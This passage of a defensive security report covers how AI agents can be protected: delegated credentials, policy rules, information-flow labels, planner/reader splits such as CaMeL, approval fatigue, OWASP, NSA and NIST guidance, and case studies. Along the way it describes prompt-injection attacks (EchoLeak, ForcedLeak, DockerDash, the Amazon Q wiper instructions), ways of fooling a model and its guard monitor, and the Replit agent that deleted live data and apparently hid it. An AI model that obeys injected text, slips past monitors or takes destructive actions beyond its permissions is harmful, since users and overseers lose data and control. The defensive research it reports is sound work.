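Credentials are harder to manage when agents pass work to one another. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) explains that an agent using Agent2Agent, a widely adopted protocol for this, can identify only its immediate caller. If the support agent asks a shipping agent to find a parcel, and the shipping agent asks a courier's agent, the courier's agent can't tell who originally authorised the request. A compromised agent in the middle could also reuse any credentials it received.

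Standards already exist for these problems, as part of or alongside OAuth, a common system for giving software limited access to an account:

- **Token exchange** can record who delegated authority to whom in a signed chain.
- **Audience restriction** makes a token valid only at the service it names.
- **Sender-constrained tokens** require the user of a token to prove possession of a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key.

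Lotfi and Karim say that current agent protocols make these protections optional. An agent therefore can't assume that the other agents in a chain use them.

### Policy languages for tool calls

A policy language lets a company write rules about a tool call's inputs as well as its name. The support agent's mail rule might look like this:

`allow send_mail(to, body) if to == stored_address(customer)`

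A rule about inputs could also have closed the gap in Claude Code's list of safe commands, by allowing a command to run on the developer's own files but not to contact an unfamiliar server. Whoever writes such rules must understand each command well enough to know which inputs are dangerous.

A skill's declared list of tools isn't binding, so the rules have to come from the agent's own permission settings. Claude Code Docs' *Configure permissions* describes such settings, which a company can store with its code and share with every developer.

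Narrower rules don't always make an agent less useful. Gandhi and colleagues tested fixes for 55 weaknesses they had found in public skills. The fixes included changing permission settings, editing the skill and replacing it with another. In 47 cases the fix blocked the researchers' attack in all three trials, and the skill still did its legitimate task. Six other fixes worked partially, and the researchers couldn't test the remaining two because of sandbox restrictions. The results are encouraging, but the researchers replayed attacks they had already built, so the tests don't show how well the fixes would resist an attacker who adapted to them.

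### Why permission checks can't prevent every leak

A company can check every action correctly and still leak data. Suppose the policy lets the support agent read confidential fraud notes, to help it decide on refunds, and write to the customer it is answering. A dishonest customer hides a request for the notes in an email. The agent reads the notes and sends them to the customer's stored address, both of which the policy permits.

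Permission to read a file and permission to send a message can each be reasonable, but together they allow an agent to leak the file's contents. Two harmless skills can also be dangerous in combination. Lotfi and Karim note that checks on individual tools can't prevent confused-deputy problems that arise from combinations of permitted actions.

Combinations of actions can also cause harm without an attacker. Lotfi and Karim describe a hospital agent that speeds up several patient discharges. Each decision is justified, but together they break a rule about how long patients should stay under observation. Most runtime checks would miss this because they evaluate each action without accounting for how earlier actions changed the situation.

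The company could forbid the support agent from sending mail after it reads the fraud notes. This would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer answer any customer whose refund claim it had checked. A less restrictive rule would need to identify which replies might contain information from the notes.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control labels data by source or sensitivity and restricts where labelled data may go. The support agent's data might have these labels:

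| Data | Can its source be trusted? | Who may receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | No | The customer and staff |
| Customer's order | Yes | The customer and staff |
| Fraud notes | Yes | Staff only |

When the agent combines data, the result keeps all the restrictions. If R(x) is the set of people who may receive x, the rule for combining x and y is:

R(x combined with y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

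A reply that draws on the email and the order may go to the customer, because the customer may receive both. If the model has also read the fraud notes, only staff may receive its reply:

{customer, staff} ∩ {staff} = {staff}

The monitor blocks this reply to the customer whether or not it can detect the fraud notes in the text, so the attacker gains nothing by asking the model to translate or disguise them.

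Labels can protect actions as well as secrets. Once the model has read the customer's email, the customer may have influenced anything the model writes, so its output is untrusted. The policy can forbid using untrusted data to choose an email's recipient or set the amount of a refund. The software would then take the recipient's address from the company's records and calculate the refund from the order.

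This protection can block harmless replies because the labels cover everything the model read, even when its reply uses only some of it. After reading the fraud notes, the model might write "Your parcel will arrive on Tuesday." The reply contains nothing confidential, but the monitor would still block it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that no one can yet reliably trace which inputs affected a model's output, so a safe system has to assume that all of them did. As an agent reads more, its output collects more labels until the agent can do almost nothing, a problem researchers call label explosion.

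Systems with information-flow control usually allow exceptions. Declassification releases specified sensitive information. For example, the company might let the customer learn whether the refund was approved, but not why. Endorsement lets software treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. For example, software might accept an order number from an email after confirming that the order belongs to the sender. Someone has to decide when each exception is safe, and a mistake can allow a flow that the labels were meant to block.

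### Planning before reading untrusted data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It uses two models. One receives the trusted request and writes a plan, while the other reads untrusted data but can't use tools. For the support agent, the first model might write this plan before seeing the email:

1. Read the next email.
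2. Ask the second model to extract the order number.
3. Look up the order.
4. Ask the second model to write a reply using the email and the order.
5. Send the reply to the address stored with the order.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan. It tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before using a tool. The hidden request for a hundred customer records can't add a step, because the plan already exists and the model that wrote it never reads the request.

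As with the two-agent form, the email can supply another customer's order number. The interpreter can trace that number to the email, so the policy can require proof that the order belongs to the sender before allowing the lookup. Without such a rule, CaMeL would follow its plan correctly but look up the other customer's order.

Planning in advance also makes the agent less flexible. If a customer reports that the parcel arrived but the lamp inside was broken, the plan has no step for ordering a replacement. The first model could write a longer plan that covers more cases, but it can't respond freely to an email it isn't allowed to read.

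Garby and Gordon (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for whether agents can complete tasks and resist prompt injection. Turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility, a measure of how well it completed the tasks. CaMeL separates planning from untrusted data with or without those checks, so the drop reflects policy enforcement rather than the use of two models.

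Garby and Gordon's own system, LLMbda, did better. It is a programming language for building agents, and every value in it has a label. A program can also copy or clear a conversation with a model. For example, one copy can read an untrusted email while the original conversation stays free of the email's label. Developers can therefore limit label explosion without using the same fixed pair of models for every task.

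Attacks on an agent built with LLMbda succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs (about 0.15%). The agent's utility was statistically indistinguishable from that of CaMeL without policy checks, even though LLMbda always enforces its own rules. These results suggest that strong enforcement doesn't have to halve an agent's usefulness. However, the comparison comes from LLMbda's designers and covers only banking tasks, where the necessary steps may be easier to predict than in customer support.

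Garby and Gordon also wrote formal proofs for LLMbda in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Such proofs can show that a system follows its rules for labelled data, but not that the rules a company has chosen forbid every harmful action.

Separating planning from reading also adds overhead. Whenever the support agent's plan needs something from an email, the second model has to extract it in a separate step, while an ordinary agent can read the email and choose its next action in one step. Developers also have to label data and write policies for each tool, which takes time even if nobody attacks the agent.

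### Attacks that wait for a later task

Many agents save information between tasks, so hostile text can affect them again later, as in the attack on ChatGPT's memory. If a hostile email makes the support agent add a misleading note to a customer's file, the agent may read the note a week later as if the company had written it.

*SPA* (2026) extends the idea of planning first to agents that keep information between requests. Its planner writes a complete program before any tool runs, so the system can check in advance how data will move between steps. Saved information keeps its labels, and the planner never sees the saved text. In the support agent's case, the note would still have the attacker's label a week later.

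The researchers also created AgentDojo-MQ, a version of the benchmark with attacks that develop over several requests. They report a trade-off between security and usefulness under strong enforcement. This makes sense because an agent may need its earlier work to plan its next task, but that work can include text from untrusted sources, which the planner must avoid.

### Human approval

A company can ask a person to approve actions that it can't evaluate with policy rules alone. Meta and Noma both recommend this for risky actions. An employee might notice that a reply includes fraud notes even if the software can't detect them. An employee can also make the exceptions that information-flow control needs, such as releasing a harmless reply that the labels would block.

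People become less careful when they have to approve too much, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Its *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each request as the number grew.

The 93% figure doesn't prove that users approved requests carelessly, because most requests may have been harmless, and a careful user would have approved those too. The rate at which users refused dangerous requests would be more informative. Still, a user who sees one dangerous request after hundreds of safe ones could easily approve it out of habit.

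Having a person check everything is also impractical. Lotfi and Karim note that an agent may make thousands of tool calls while a person reviews only a few decisions. If each review took ten seconds, reviewing a thousand calls would take nearly three hours. The company would lose much of the time it hoped to save by using an agent.

Products reduce the number of approval requests by letting users give lasting approval. Claude Code Docs list a separate "don't ask again" behaviour for each type of tool, so the same answer can have different effects, and users may not realise which later actions they have approved. Gandhi and colleagues describe how, if a user has chosen "always allow" for a shell command, a skill's instructions can lead the agent to run that command without another approval request.

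In OX Security's September 2026 test with Haiku 3.5, an older model, an "always allow" approval for one harmless file also gave a malicious MCP server access to sensitive files. According to Infosecurity Magazine, these included .env, a file where developers often keep passwords and access keys.

Anthropic replied that a model's ability to spot malicious content isn't a security boundary. That fairly describes what a model can guarantee, but it means the user's approval was the main protection. A permission limited to the harmless file would have protected the sensitive one whatever the model did.

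Anthropic defended how its MCP software starts local servers on the grounds that the user gives permission. Approval fatigue also weakens this defence, because a request for approval protects users only if they understand it and have time to consider it.

### Letting another model approve actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces many approval requests with a classifier, a model that reviews proposed actions. Anthropic presents it as a safer alternative to turning off all approval requests. The classifier doesn't get tired as a person would, and it can judge some things that a simple rule can't, such as whether a command fits the user's task.

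*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to relying on a model as a reference monitor, because an attacker may be able to fool it too. Adding a second model doesn't necessarily solve this. The paper cites research in which attackers developed separate attacks on a model and its guard, then combined them to get past both. It also argues that nobody can prove a model will always apply a policy correctly, because there is no exact specification of what the model should permit in every situation.

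A classifier is more useful when fixed rules limit the damage it can permit by mistake. If the support agent's token covers only one customer, the agent can't read other customers' records even if the classifier mistakenly approves a query for a hundred of them. Claude Code can combine its classifier with permission rules and an optional sandbox. The classifier can then assess unusual actions while the rules and sandbox limit what the agent can reach.

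People could also review fewer actions and give each one more attention. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research that uses labels when planning a task, so that the agent needs fewer approvals and can still do its work. For the support agent, the software could send routine replies automatically and ask an employee about a reply only when its labels conflict with the policy. The employee would still need to see which confidential data the agent had read, because this might not be obvious from the reply.

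### Turning a request into a policy

A monitor can enforce a policy perfectly and still permit the wrong action if the policy is wrong. Suppose the company tells its agent, "Help customers with late parcels, but don't share sensitive data." A customer's address may be sensitive if a neighbour asks for it, but the courier needs it to deliver the parcel. A formal policy has to spell out this distinction, which the company would expect an employee to understand without being told.

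According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a formal policy correctly translates a natural-language instruction if both permit the same actions in every situation the agent can reach. The paper calls this mutual entailment. No one can fully check it when the instruction is ambiguous, because two reasonable people may disagree about what the instruction permits.

Existing systems often have a language model write the policy P without independently checking the result. A mistake in P can be hard to notice because the monitor will enforce it consistently. The paper suggests limiting the forms that instructions and policies can take, which could make a translation easier to check. It also calls for translation methods with a known limit on how far P can differ from N. Researchers have yet to develop methods that meet these requirements for open-ended tasks.

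The policy may also need to change while the agent works, for instance to let it write to the warehouse. An employee could approve the extra permission, but frequent changes would bring back approval fatigue. Letting the agent change its own policy would be worse, because an attacker could use hostile text to make it ask for whatever permissions the attacker needed.

An explicit policy still has practical advantages over a model's judgement. A person can read it before the agent starts work, and investigators can later find the rule that permitted an action. If a company removes a permission and the enforcement stays the same, everything the old policy blocked remains blocked. The side effects of retraining a model to refuse a particular request are much harder to predict.

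### The gap between intent and action

Policies describe what people care about, but a monitor often has access only to technical details. The company may want its agent to tell customers only about their own orders. The operating system detects a program sending data to a mail server. The mail tool receives a recipient and some text, but may be unable to determine whose order the text describes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this difference the semantic gap.

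Conventional software enforces limits at several layers. An operating system can control which files a browser may change, while the browser controls which website may receive a particular cookie. Each layer has the information it needs for its decision. An agent can turn one sentence from a user into shell commands, web requests and database queries, so no single layer has easy access to information about both the user's intention and the effects of the agent's actions.

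Zou and colleagues propose connecting these decisions through AgentKernel, a security layer between agents and the operating system. It would label incoming text, control what the agent remembers and check what its tools do on the computer. For example, if a tool had permission to read one file but started a program that opened another, AgentKernel could compare the program's behaviour with the original permission.

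Zou and colleagues argue that stronger enforcement would let companies give agents more useful tools. This is plausible, because a powerful tool is safer when the company can control exactly how an agent uses it. But AgentKernel would add a lot of software to the trusted computing base. Mistakes in its handling of identity, memory or tool permissions could affect every agent that relied on it.

### Tracing what influenced an output

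Label explosion would be less of a problem if software could identify which inputs affected a reply. For example, if it found that the fraud notes had no effect on the sentence about Tuesday's delivery, it could send that sentence to the customer even though the model had read the notes.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring how much information an output contains about each input, instead of giving the output the full label of every input. Another method would be to remove or change an input and observe whether the agent's actions change. If the delivery date stayed the same without the fraud notes, the notes probably didn't influence it. Researchers might also examine the model's internal workings to trace the influence more directly.

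These methods would have to be very reliable before a monitor could use them to release confidential data. A single test with the fraud notes removed might miss an influence that appears only with different wording. Even a small chance of error on each reply could cause frequent leaks if a company's agent sent thousands of replies a day.

Developers can reduce the problem now by labelling smaller pieces of information. A single label for the whole conversation would cover both the order and the fraud notes, while separate labels for each message or tool result would keep them apart until the model reads them together. A web agent could label text by the website it came from. But the developer has to decide where each piece begins and ends, and a single document may contain text from several sources.

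## What do the main security frameworks put first?

A company with limited time may use a published framework to decide whether to vet its agent's components first or limit what the agent can do first. OWASP publishes two ranked lists of risks, the US National Security Agency (NSA) has issued guidance on MCP, and NIST has summarised what companies and researchers told it about agent security.

### OWASP's list for language model applications

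OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models (LLMs). *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, describes how the ranking changed in the August 2026 edition.

| Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads changes its behaviour | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes confidential data | 2 | 2 |
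| Excessive agency | The model can take damaging actions that its job doesn't require | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | Third-party models, data or software bring in flaws or hostile changes | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data that shapes the model | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or interrupts the service | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | Credible but false output leads to a bad decision or action | 9 | 7 |
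| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Outsiders extract instructions or other material from the model's input | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers exploit the way an application stores and retrieves text for the model | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

Excessive agency, the entry closest to the capability approach, rose above supply chain, the entry closest to component trust. Supply chain and data and model poisoning each fell one place only because excessive agency passed them, so the ranking doesn't show that practitioners now consider hostile components less dangerous than they did in 2025.

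### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project built classifiers to sort these records and found enough detail in 6,639 of them. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, said this was the first time in three years that it had enough data to influence the decision.

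The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incident data for one-quarter:

final score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

The project's leaders gave the vote more weight so that one unusual year of data couldn't overturn the practitioners' judgement. The data still had a quarter of the weight, enough to move an entry when it differed widely from the vote.

The vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

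The published weights don't fully explain the order. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of each risk's two ranks, prompt injection would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, because it came first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the data. Sensitive information disclosure probably came second in both, since it finished second overall and Invicti says the vote and the data fully agreed on it. It would then score 2 and finish ahead of prompt injection. OWASP must therefore have combined something more detailed than ranks, such as the number of votes, or adjusted the result afterwards.

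### What a rank can show

A high rank shows that many practitioners worry about a risk, and in the 2026 edition it also partly reflects recorded incidents. In the OWASP (2026) announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says expert opinion and recorded incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency.

A rank doesn't show how far apart two risks are, so excessive agency might be far more serious than supply chain risk or only slightly more so. The incident data is also limited. A vulnerability database records flaws whether or not anyone exploited them, so the number of entries doesn't measure losses.

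OWASP's explanation for prompt injection could also apply to supply chain, because registries that block hostile packages keep them out of the incident record.

The entries also overlap, because some describe how an attacker gets in, some a weakness and some a result. In ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's agents, a stranger's text manipulated the agent (prompt injection), the agent could search more records than the task needed (excessive agency), and customer data could have leaked (sensitive information disclosure). Anyone classifying such a case has to choose one entry for it or count it under several.

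### Excessive agency and least agency

OWASP attributes excessive agency mainly to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. An agent has too much functionality if, for example, a tool it uses to read documents can also delete them. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the entry from the previous edition, gives examples of the other two. A tool that only needs to read a database has too many permissions if its account can also change and delete records. An application has too much autonomy if it deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

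Least agency, OWASP's extension of least privilege to autonomy, addresses the third cause. Suppose the support agent needs permission to refund up to £50 per order to do its job. Granting only that permission satisfies least privilege, but a hostile email or a mistake could still lead the agent to issue a thousand refunds overnight. Under least agency, the company would also ask how many refunds the agent needs to issue without human review.

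OWASP recommends that the systems receiving an agent's requests check each one against a policy, rather than relying on the model to decide what is allowed. This advice closely follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. For the support agent, the payment system would enforce the limit on refunds.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees that agents need less freedom. ReversingLabs quotes him as saying that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", directed at the right thing. He argues that an agent needs freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, and that nobody can approve its behaviour in advance because the agent generates it afresh each time it runs. He would rather detect failures quickly and help the system learn from them.

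Maccherone's argument works best for failures that a company can reverse. Quick detection wouldn't retrieve customer records that an attacker had already copied. A company can also forbid a few actions without predicting everything an agent might do. For example, it can block refunds above £50 without knowing why the agent might attempt one.

### The first four risks for agents

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The LLM list treats the model as one part of an application, while the agentic list covers models that use tools, keep memories and take actions. Invicti reports that OWASP considers neither list complete without the other.

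*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) introduces the list and connects several entries to real cases. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by one of the list's leaders, explains how each risk works.

**Agent goal hijack** comes first, and includes indirect prompt injection through an email, a PDF or another agent's output. The example is based on EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread. Copilot instead collects earlier emails and attachments and sends them outside the company, without the employee having to click anything.

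**Tool misuse and exploitation** is second. The agent uses legitimate tools, with valid permissions, in a harmful way. For example, a company might ask an agent to "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker tricks the agent into treating current records as old, so it uses permissions it already has to delete them and then email the summary and the affected data to an outsider.

**Identity and privilege abuse** is third, and covers agents that acquire more authority than they should have. In the slides' example, a coding agent leaks its powerful GitHub token to a less privileged agent while handing over a task. An attacker then uses the second agent as a confused deputy by asking it to make a private code repository public or delete it.

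**Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities** are fourth and cover altered or impersonated components, including the tools, prompts and connections to other agents that an agent loads while it works.

Three of these four risks can cause harm even if every component is genuine, which fits the capability view. However, two of OWASP's examples would fit better under each other's headings, judged by how the attacker got in. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the attack on Amazon's Q coding extension as an example of tool misuse, although the attacker got the hostile instruction into the extension itself. They give the GitHub MCP exploit as an example of a supply chain vulnerability, although GitHub's server was genuine and the hostile text could come from a public issue.

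The Replit deletion appears under rogue agents, the tenth entry in the agentic list, so a company that worked through the list in order would reach it last. That heading emphasizes the agent's apparent concealment, but the deletion also required direct access to live data and an unenforced code freeze. In the LLM list, the case would fit under excessive agency, which ranks third.

Sotiropoulos combines the two approaches in his advice on prevention. He recommends strict limits on tools, separate approval for each action and credentials tied to a specific workflow. For third-party components, he recommends signed records, bills of materials, pinned versions and sandboxing. He also warns against loading a third-party tool "without attestation or sandboxing" (attestation is verifiable evidence of what the tool is). Taken literally, this lets a company choose either one. Neither would be enough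 alone for the support agent's database server, because a sandboxed server still handles customer records and an attested one may still have a flaw.

OWASP's newer work leans towards limiting capability. In September 2026 it announced that it had been given the Agent Control Standard, which extends its guidance towards enforcing controls while an agent runs. According to OWASP's *Resources Library*, the standard is meant to make agents inspectable and traceable, so that companies don't have to rely on systems they can't examine.

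### The NSA's guidance on MCP

The NSA's MCP guidance, published in May 2026, recommends controls, so it is closer to a task list than OWASP's rankings of risks are. Some of the controls establish whether a component deserves trust, some limit what the component or the agent can do, and others do both.

| Recommendation | What the NSA advises | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Choose supported projects | Prefer maintained servers and apply the strictest available code audit | Component check |
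| Design for boundaries | Keep sensitive data apart, filter outgoing connections and verify tools found while the agent runs | Both |
| Validate parameters | Check each tool call's inputs against expected formats, ranges and context | Capability limit |
| Constrain and sandbox tools | Deny access to files and networks that a tool doesn't need | Capability limit |
| Sign and verify messages | Confirm who sent a message, that nobody altered it and that it hasn't expired | Component check |
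| Filter and monitor outputs | Inspect each tool's output before passing it on | Both |
| Log activity | Record calls, inputs and identities, with hashes of results where feasible | Both |
| Track and patch flaws | Keep an inventory of agents and tools, with their versions and known problems | Component check |
| Scan the network | Find servers that are unauthorised, vulnerable or open to outsiders | Both |

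This gives three component checks, two capability limits and four recommendations that serve both purposes. The division requires some judgement. For example, signing applies component-trust methods to messages between components, and an expiry time also limits how long someone can reuse a message.

The NSA lists choosing supported projects first, but it doesn't present the order as a ranking. The order roughly follows the life of a system, from choosing a server to finding forgotten ones. The NSA also notes that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, which is a reason to check whether a server is maintained before installing it.

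Several of the weaknesses it describes involve permissions. MCP makes authorisation optional, and many implementations require no login. After a user approves a server, its operator can often add new abilities or give it access to more data without asking again. A company might therefore approve a harmless weather service that someone later adapts to process sensitive information. A firm limit on the service's access would still apply after that change.

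The NSA blames the GitHub MCP case on the blanket access that users gave the tools, which covered both public and private repositories. OWASP considers it a supply chain problem, and Willison uses it to illustrate a dangerous combination of abilities. The remedies these explanations suggest are, respectively, narrowing the tool's access, vetting what it returns, and separating private data from public text.

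The NSA also advises treating a tool's output as untrusted even after vetting the tool. A genuine mail tool, for example, can still return an email written by an attacker.

### What commenters told NIST

In January 2026, NIST asked the public for evidence and advice on agent security. In May, it published a report on the replies, NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). The report records what commenters said and is not NIST guidance. Commenters widely agreed that agents create new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. They also agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

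The filings themselves show which controls commenters preferred. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute, covers more than 80 substantive comments. They report that commenters most often recommended a combination of least privilege, isolation and governance while the agent runs. Their main findings can be sorted in the same way as the NSA's recommendations:

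- **Capability limits:** least privilege, sandboxing, enforcement outside the model, and human oversight that increases with the stakes.
- **Component checks:** signed metadata and records of where data came from.
- **Both:** verifiable identities for agents, tied to narrow credentials that their owners can quickly revoke.

Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum argued for at least one enforcement layer that sits outside the model and applies its rules the same way every time. Other commenters cited adaptive attacks that got past defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks more than 90% of the time. Wallsten and Lam say commenters explicitly rejected relying on the model to refuse.

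This preference for capability limits partly reflects the questions NIST asked. NIST focused on new risks from machine learning rather than ordinary software defects, and one of its five groups of questions was about limiting and monitoring the environments where agents run. A commenter could consider package security essential but say little about it because existing standards already cover it. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks, including one on secure software development, rather than build a new one.

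Commenters also had commercial interests. For example, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for running agents in virtual machines rather than containers, because containers share the core of the host's operating system. The technical difference is real, but a company may also benefit if a standard favours the design it already uses. Wallsten and Lam raise this concern about agent identity, where several companies want NIST to build on their own approaches. They add that even a voluntary standard can become hard to avoid once courts, insurers and government buyers adopt it.

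### Does any framework say what to do first?

OWASP, the NSA and many of NIST's commenters agree that the model can be fooled and that something outside it should limit the consequences. OWASP states this most directly in its 2026 LLM list, which advises companies to stop trying to build a model that can't be fooled and to design the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks". OWASP and the NSA also recommend checking components, so neither treats limits on capability as a complete defence.

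The frameworks differ in order mainly because they order different things. Both OWASP lists rank risks and put supply chain fourth. The NSA lists controls and starts with choosing a component. The filings show which controls commenters recommended most often.

Bargury's claim that the rise of excessive agency "tells enterprises where to start" goes further than OWASP's ranking supports. A company also needs to know how much each control would reduce its own risk, what the control would cost and which protections it already has, and the ranking doesn't measure any of these. If the support agent already has a narrow credential but installs every skill from a public marketplace without review, vetting the skills would probably reduce risk more than narrowing the credential further.

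The order also depends on whether the agent is already running. Before a new database server handles any records, a company has to decide whether to install it. If an unvetted server is already connected to the whole customer table, the company can restrict its access or disconnect it during the audit.

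## Which approach would have prevented more of the recorded harm?

Counting past incidents by cause is a misleading way to compare the two approaches, because most incidents needed several things to go wrong. ForcedLeak, for example, depended on a public form, an agent with wide access and an expired domain, and removing any one of these would have stopped the leak. If such an incident is counted under every cause, the shares add up to more than 100%, and if it is counted under only one, the result depends on which cause the person counting chooses.

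A simple count also gives a flaw that researchers reported privately the same weight as a campaign that reached real users.

OWASP's quarterly round-ups of AI security incidents don't allow a useful count of the harm each approach would have prevented. The list for the second quarter of 2025 includes both documented exploits and vulnerability research, as well as a scam that used a deepfaked voice against banks (OWASP, 2025). SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes a case from the early 2026 round-up, in which attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help break into Mexican government agencies. The attackers were the ones using the AI tools, so neither vetting an agent's components nor limiting its permissions is relevant. OWASP says the early 2026 round-up isn't meant to be exhaustive, and the next one covers only six selected cases, so a count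 would mostly reflect the editors' choices.

### The attack on Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Developers can use it through an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code or a command-line agent that can run commands on their computers. In July 2025 an outsider tried to make the command-line agent delete users' files and cloud resources by adding code to the extension.

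Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieces together the attack from public records of the code:

1. On 13 July, someone using the GitHub name lkmanka58 saved a file containing the hostile instructions in the extension's code repository.
2. Twenty minutes later, the same account changed the script that packages the extension, so that it would fetch the file and add it to the extension's source code. The script did this only when building a version for release, which kept the hostile code out of tests.
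3. On 17 July, AWS released version 1.84.0 with the hostile code inside.
4. About a day later, developers removed the change from the repository. AWS released a clean version, 1.85.0, on 19 July, about 31 hours after the compromised one.

The instructions told the agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. PromptRiskDB's *Code to Deploy Destructive AI Agent Discovered in Amazon Q VS Code*, a copy of a public case record, adds that the instructions told it to start with the user's home directory, then use any AWS credentials it found to shut down servers and delete stored data and user accounts. The code started the agent with two settings that made it trust every tool and never ask for confirmation.

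None of this happened. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says a syntax error prevented the malicious code from changing anything in customers' environments. The hacker claimed to have made the wiper defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security, but nobody has confirmed this. OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025) instead credits "safeguards" with preventing damage, which is hard to reconcile with AWS's explanation. It also says the update exposed nearly a million users, but that is close to the extension's total number of installs, and far fewer users may have received version 1.84.0.

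In its first bulletin on the incident, AWS said that someone had "attempted" to modify the code and that the issue hadn't affected end users. Two days later, AWS acknowledged that it had distributed the malicious code to users.

The attacker got in with a repository access token that AWS says was "inappropriately scoped". In a separate bulletin, AWS (2025) describes how an outsider could steal such a token by submitting code that, when an automated build service ran it, could read the token from the service's memory. This fits the hacker's claim to have submitted a contribution in late June from an account with no special access. However, Zenity Labs found no record of the known account interacting with the repository that month, and The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* quotes Zenity's co-founder as saying that nobody had yet seen the change that extracted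 the token.

### Was it a component failure or a permission failure?

The Amazon Q attack can count as a failure of component trust because users installed an official extension that contained hostile code. It can also count as a failure to limit capability because the instructions in that code were dangerous only if the agent could delete files and use cloud credentials without approval.

The security company Nudge Security published what appears to be the same alert under two headings on the same day, *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a supply chain attack* (2025) and *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025). OWASP's agentic list uses the attack as an example of tool misuse. Help Net Security, reporting on Noma's work, groups the attack with the Replit deletion among patterns that "do not need an attacker at all", even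 though an attacker planted the instructions.

The component became malicious partly because of a permission failure. If AWS had given the build service a token that could only read the repository, stealing it wouldn't have let the attacker change the code. Least privilege at the supplier would therefore have protected customers even if they had done nothing to limit their own agents.

The case record that PromptRiskDB copied describes the attack as seven steps, including the theft of the credential, the change to the repository and the agent's instructions to delete data. This is more useful for prevention than a single heading would be, because a defender can ask which control would have interrupted each step.

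Vetting the July release wouldn't have protected Amazon Q from other attacks. In October, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) described prompt injection flaws in the genuine product. If a user had the agent work with a malicious file, the agent could run certain commands without asking for confirmation.

### Two questions about eight incidents

For each incident, an analyst can ask separately whether verified components would have prevented it and whether narrower permissions would have prevented it or reduced its harm. Both answers can be yes, so the analyst does not need to assign the incident a single cause.

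This section introduces two of the eight cases below. In DockerDash, according to Help Net Security, an attacker hid instructions in the metadata of a Docker image, a packaged program with everything it needs to run. When Docker's AI assistant, Gordon, inspected the image, it ran the attacker's commands on the developer's computer. In ContextCrush, a coding agent looked up documentation in a poisoned library, then followed hidden instructions to copy local files into a GitHub issue the attacker controlled.

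| Incident | Recorded harm | Would verified components have prevented it? | Would narrower permissions have prevented or reduced it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension | Hostile code reached users but failed | **Probably**, if someone had reviewed the release | **Probably**, if the limits also covered the extension |
| postmark-mcp | Copied users' emails | **Yes**, by reviewing the new version | **Uncertain**, because the server needed to send mail |
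| ClawHub skills | Offered malware to users; total losses unknown | **Probably**, by reviewing the installation instructions | **Probably not**, where users ran the malware themselves |
| skills.sh campaign | Distributed credential-stealing instructions; number of victims unknown | **Probably**, by reviewing every file and later changes | **Probably**, by keeping passwords and keys out of reach |
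| ForcedLeak | Researchers demonstrated it; no known loss | **No**, although checking who owned the allowed domain would have | **Yes**, by limiting which records the agent could search |
| Replit deletion | Deleted live data, which the user later restored | **No** | **Yes**, by keeping the agent away from live data |
| DockerDash | No victim named | **Uncertain**, because the agent was inspecting the image | **Probably**, by not letting an inspection run commands |
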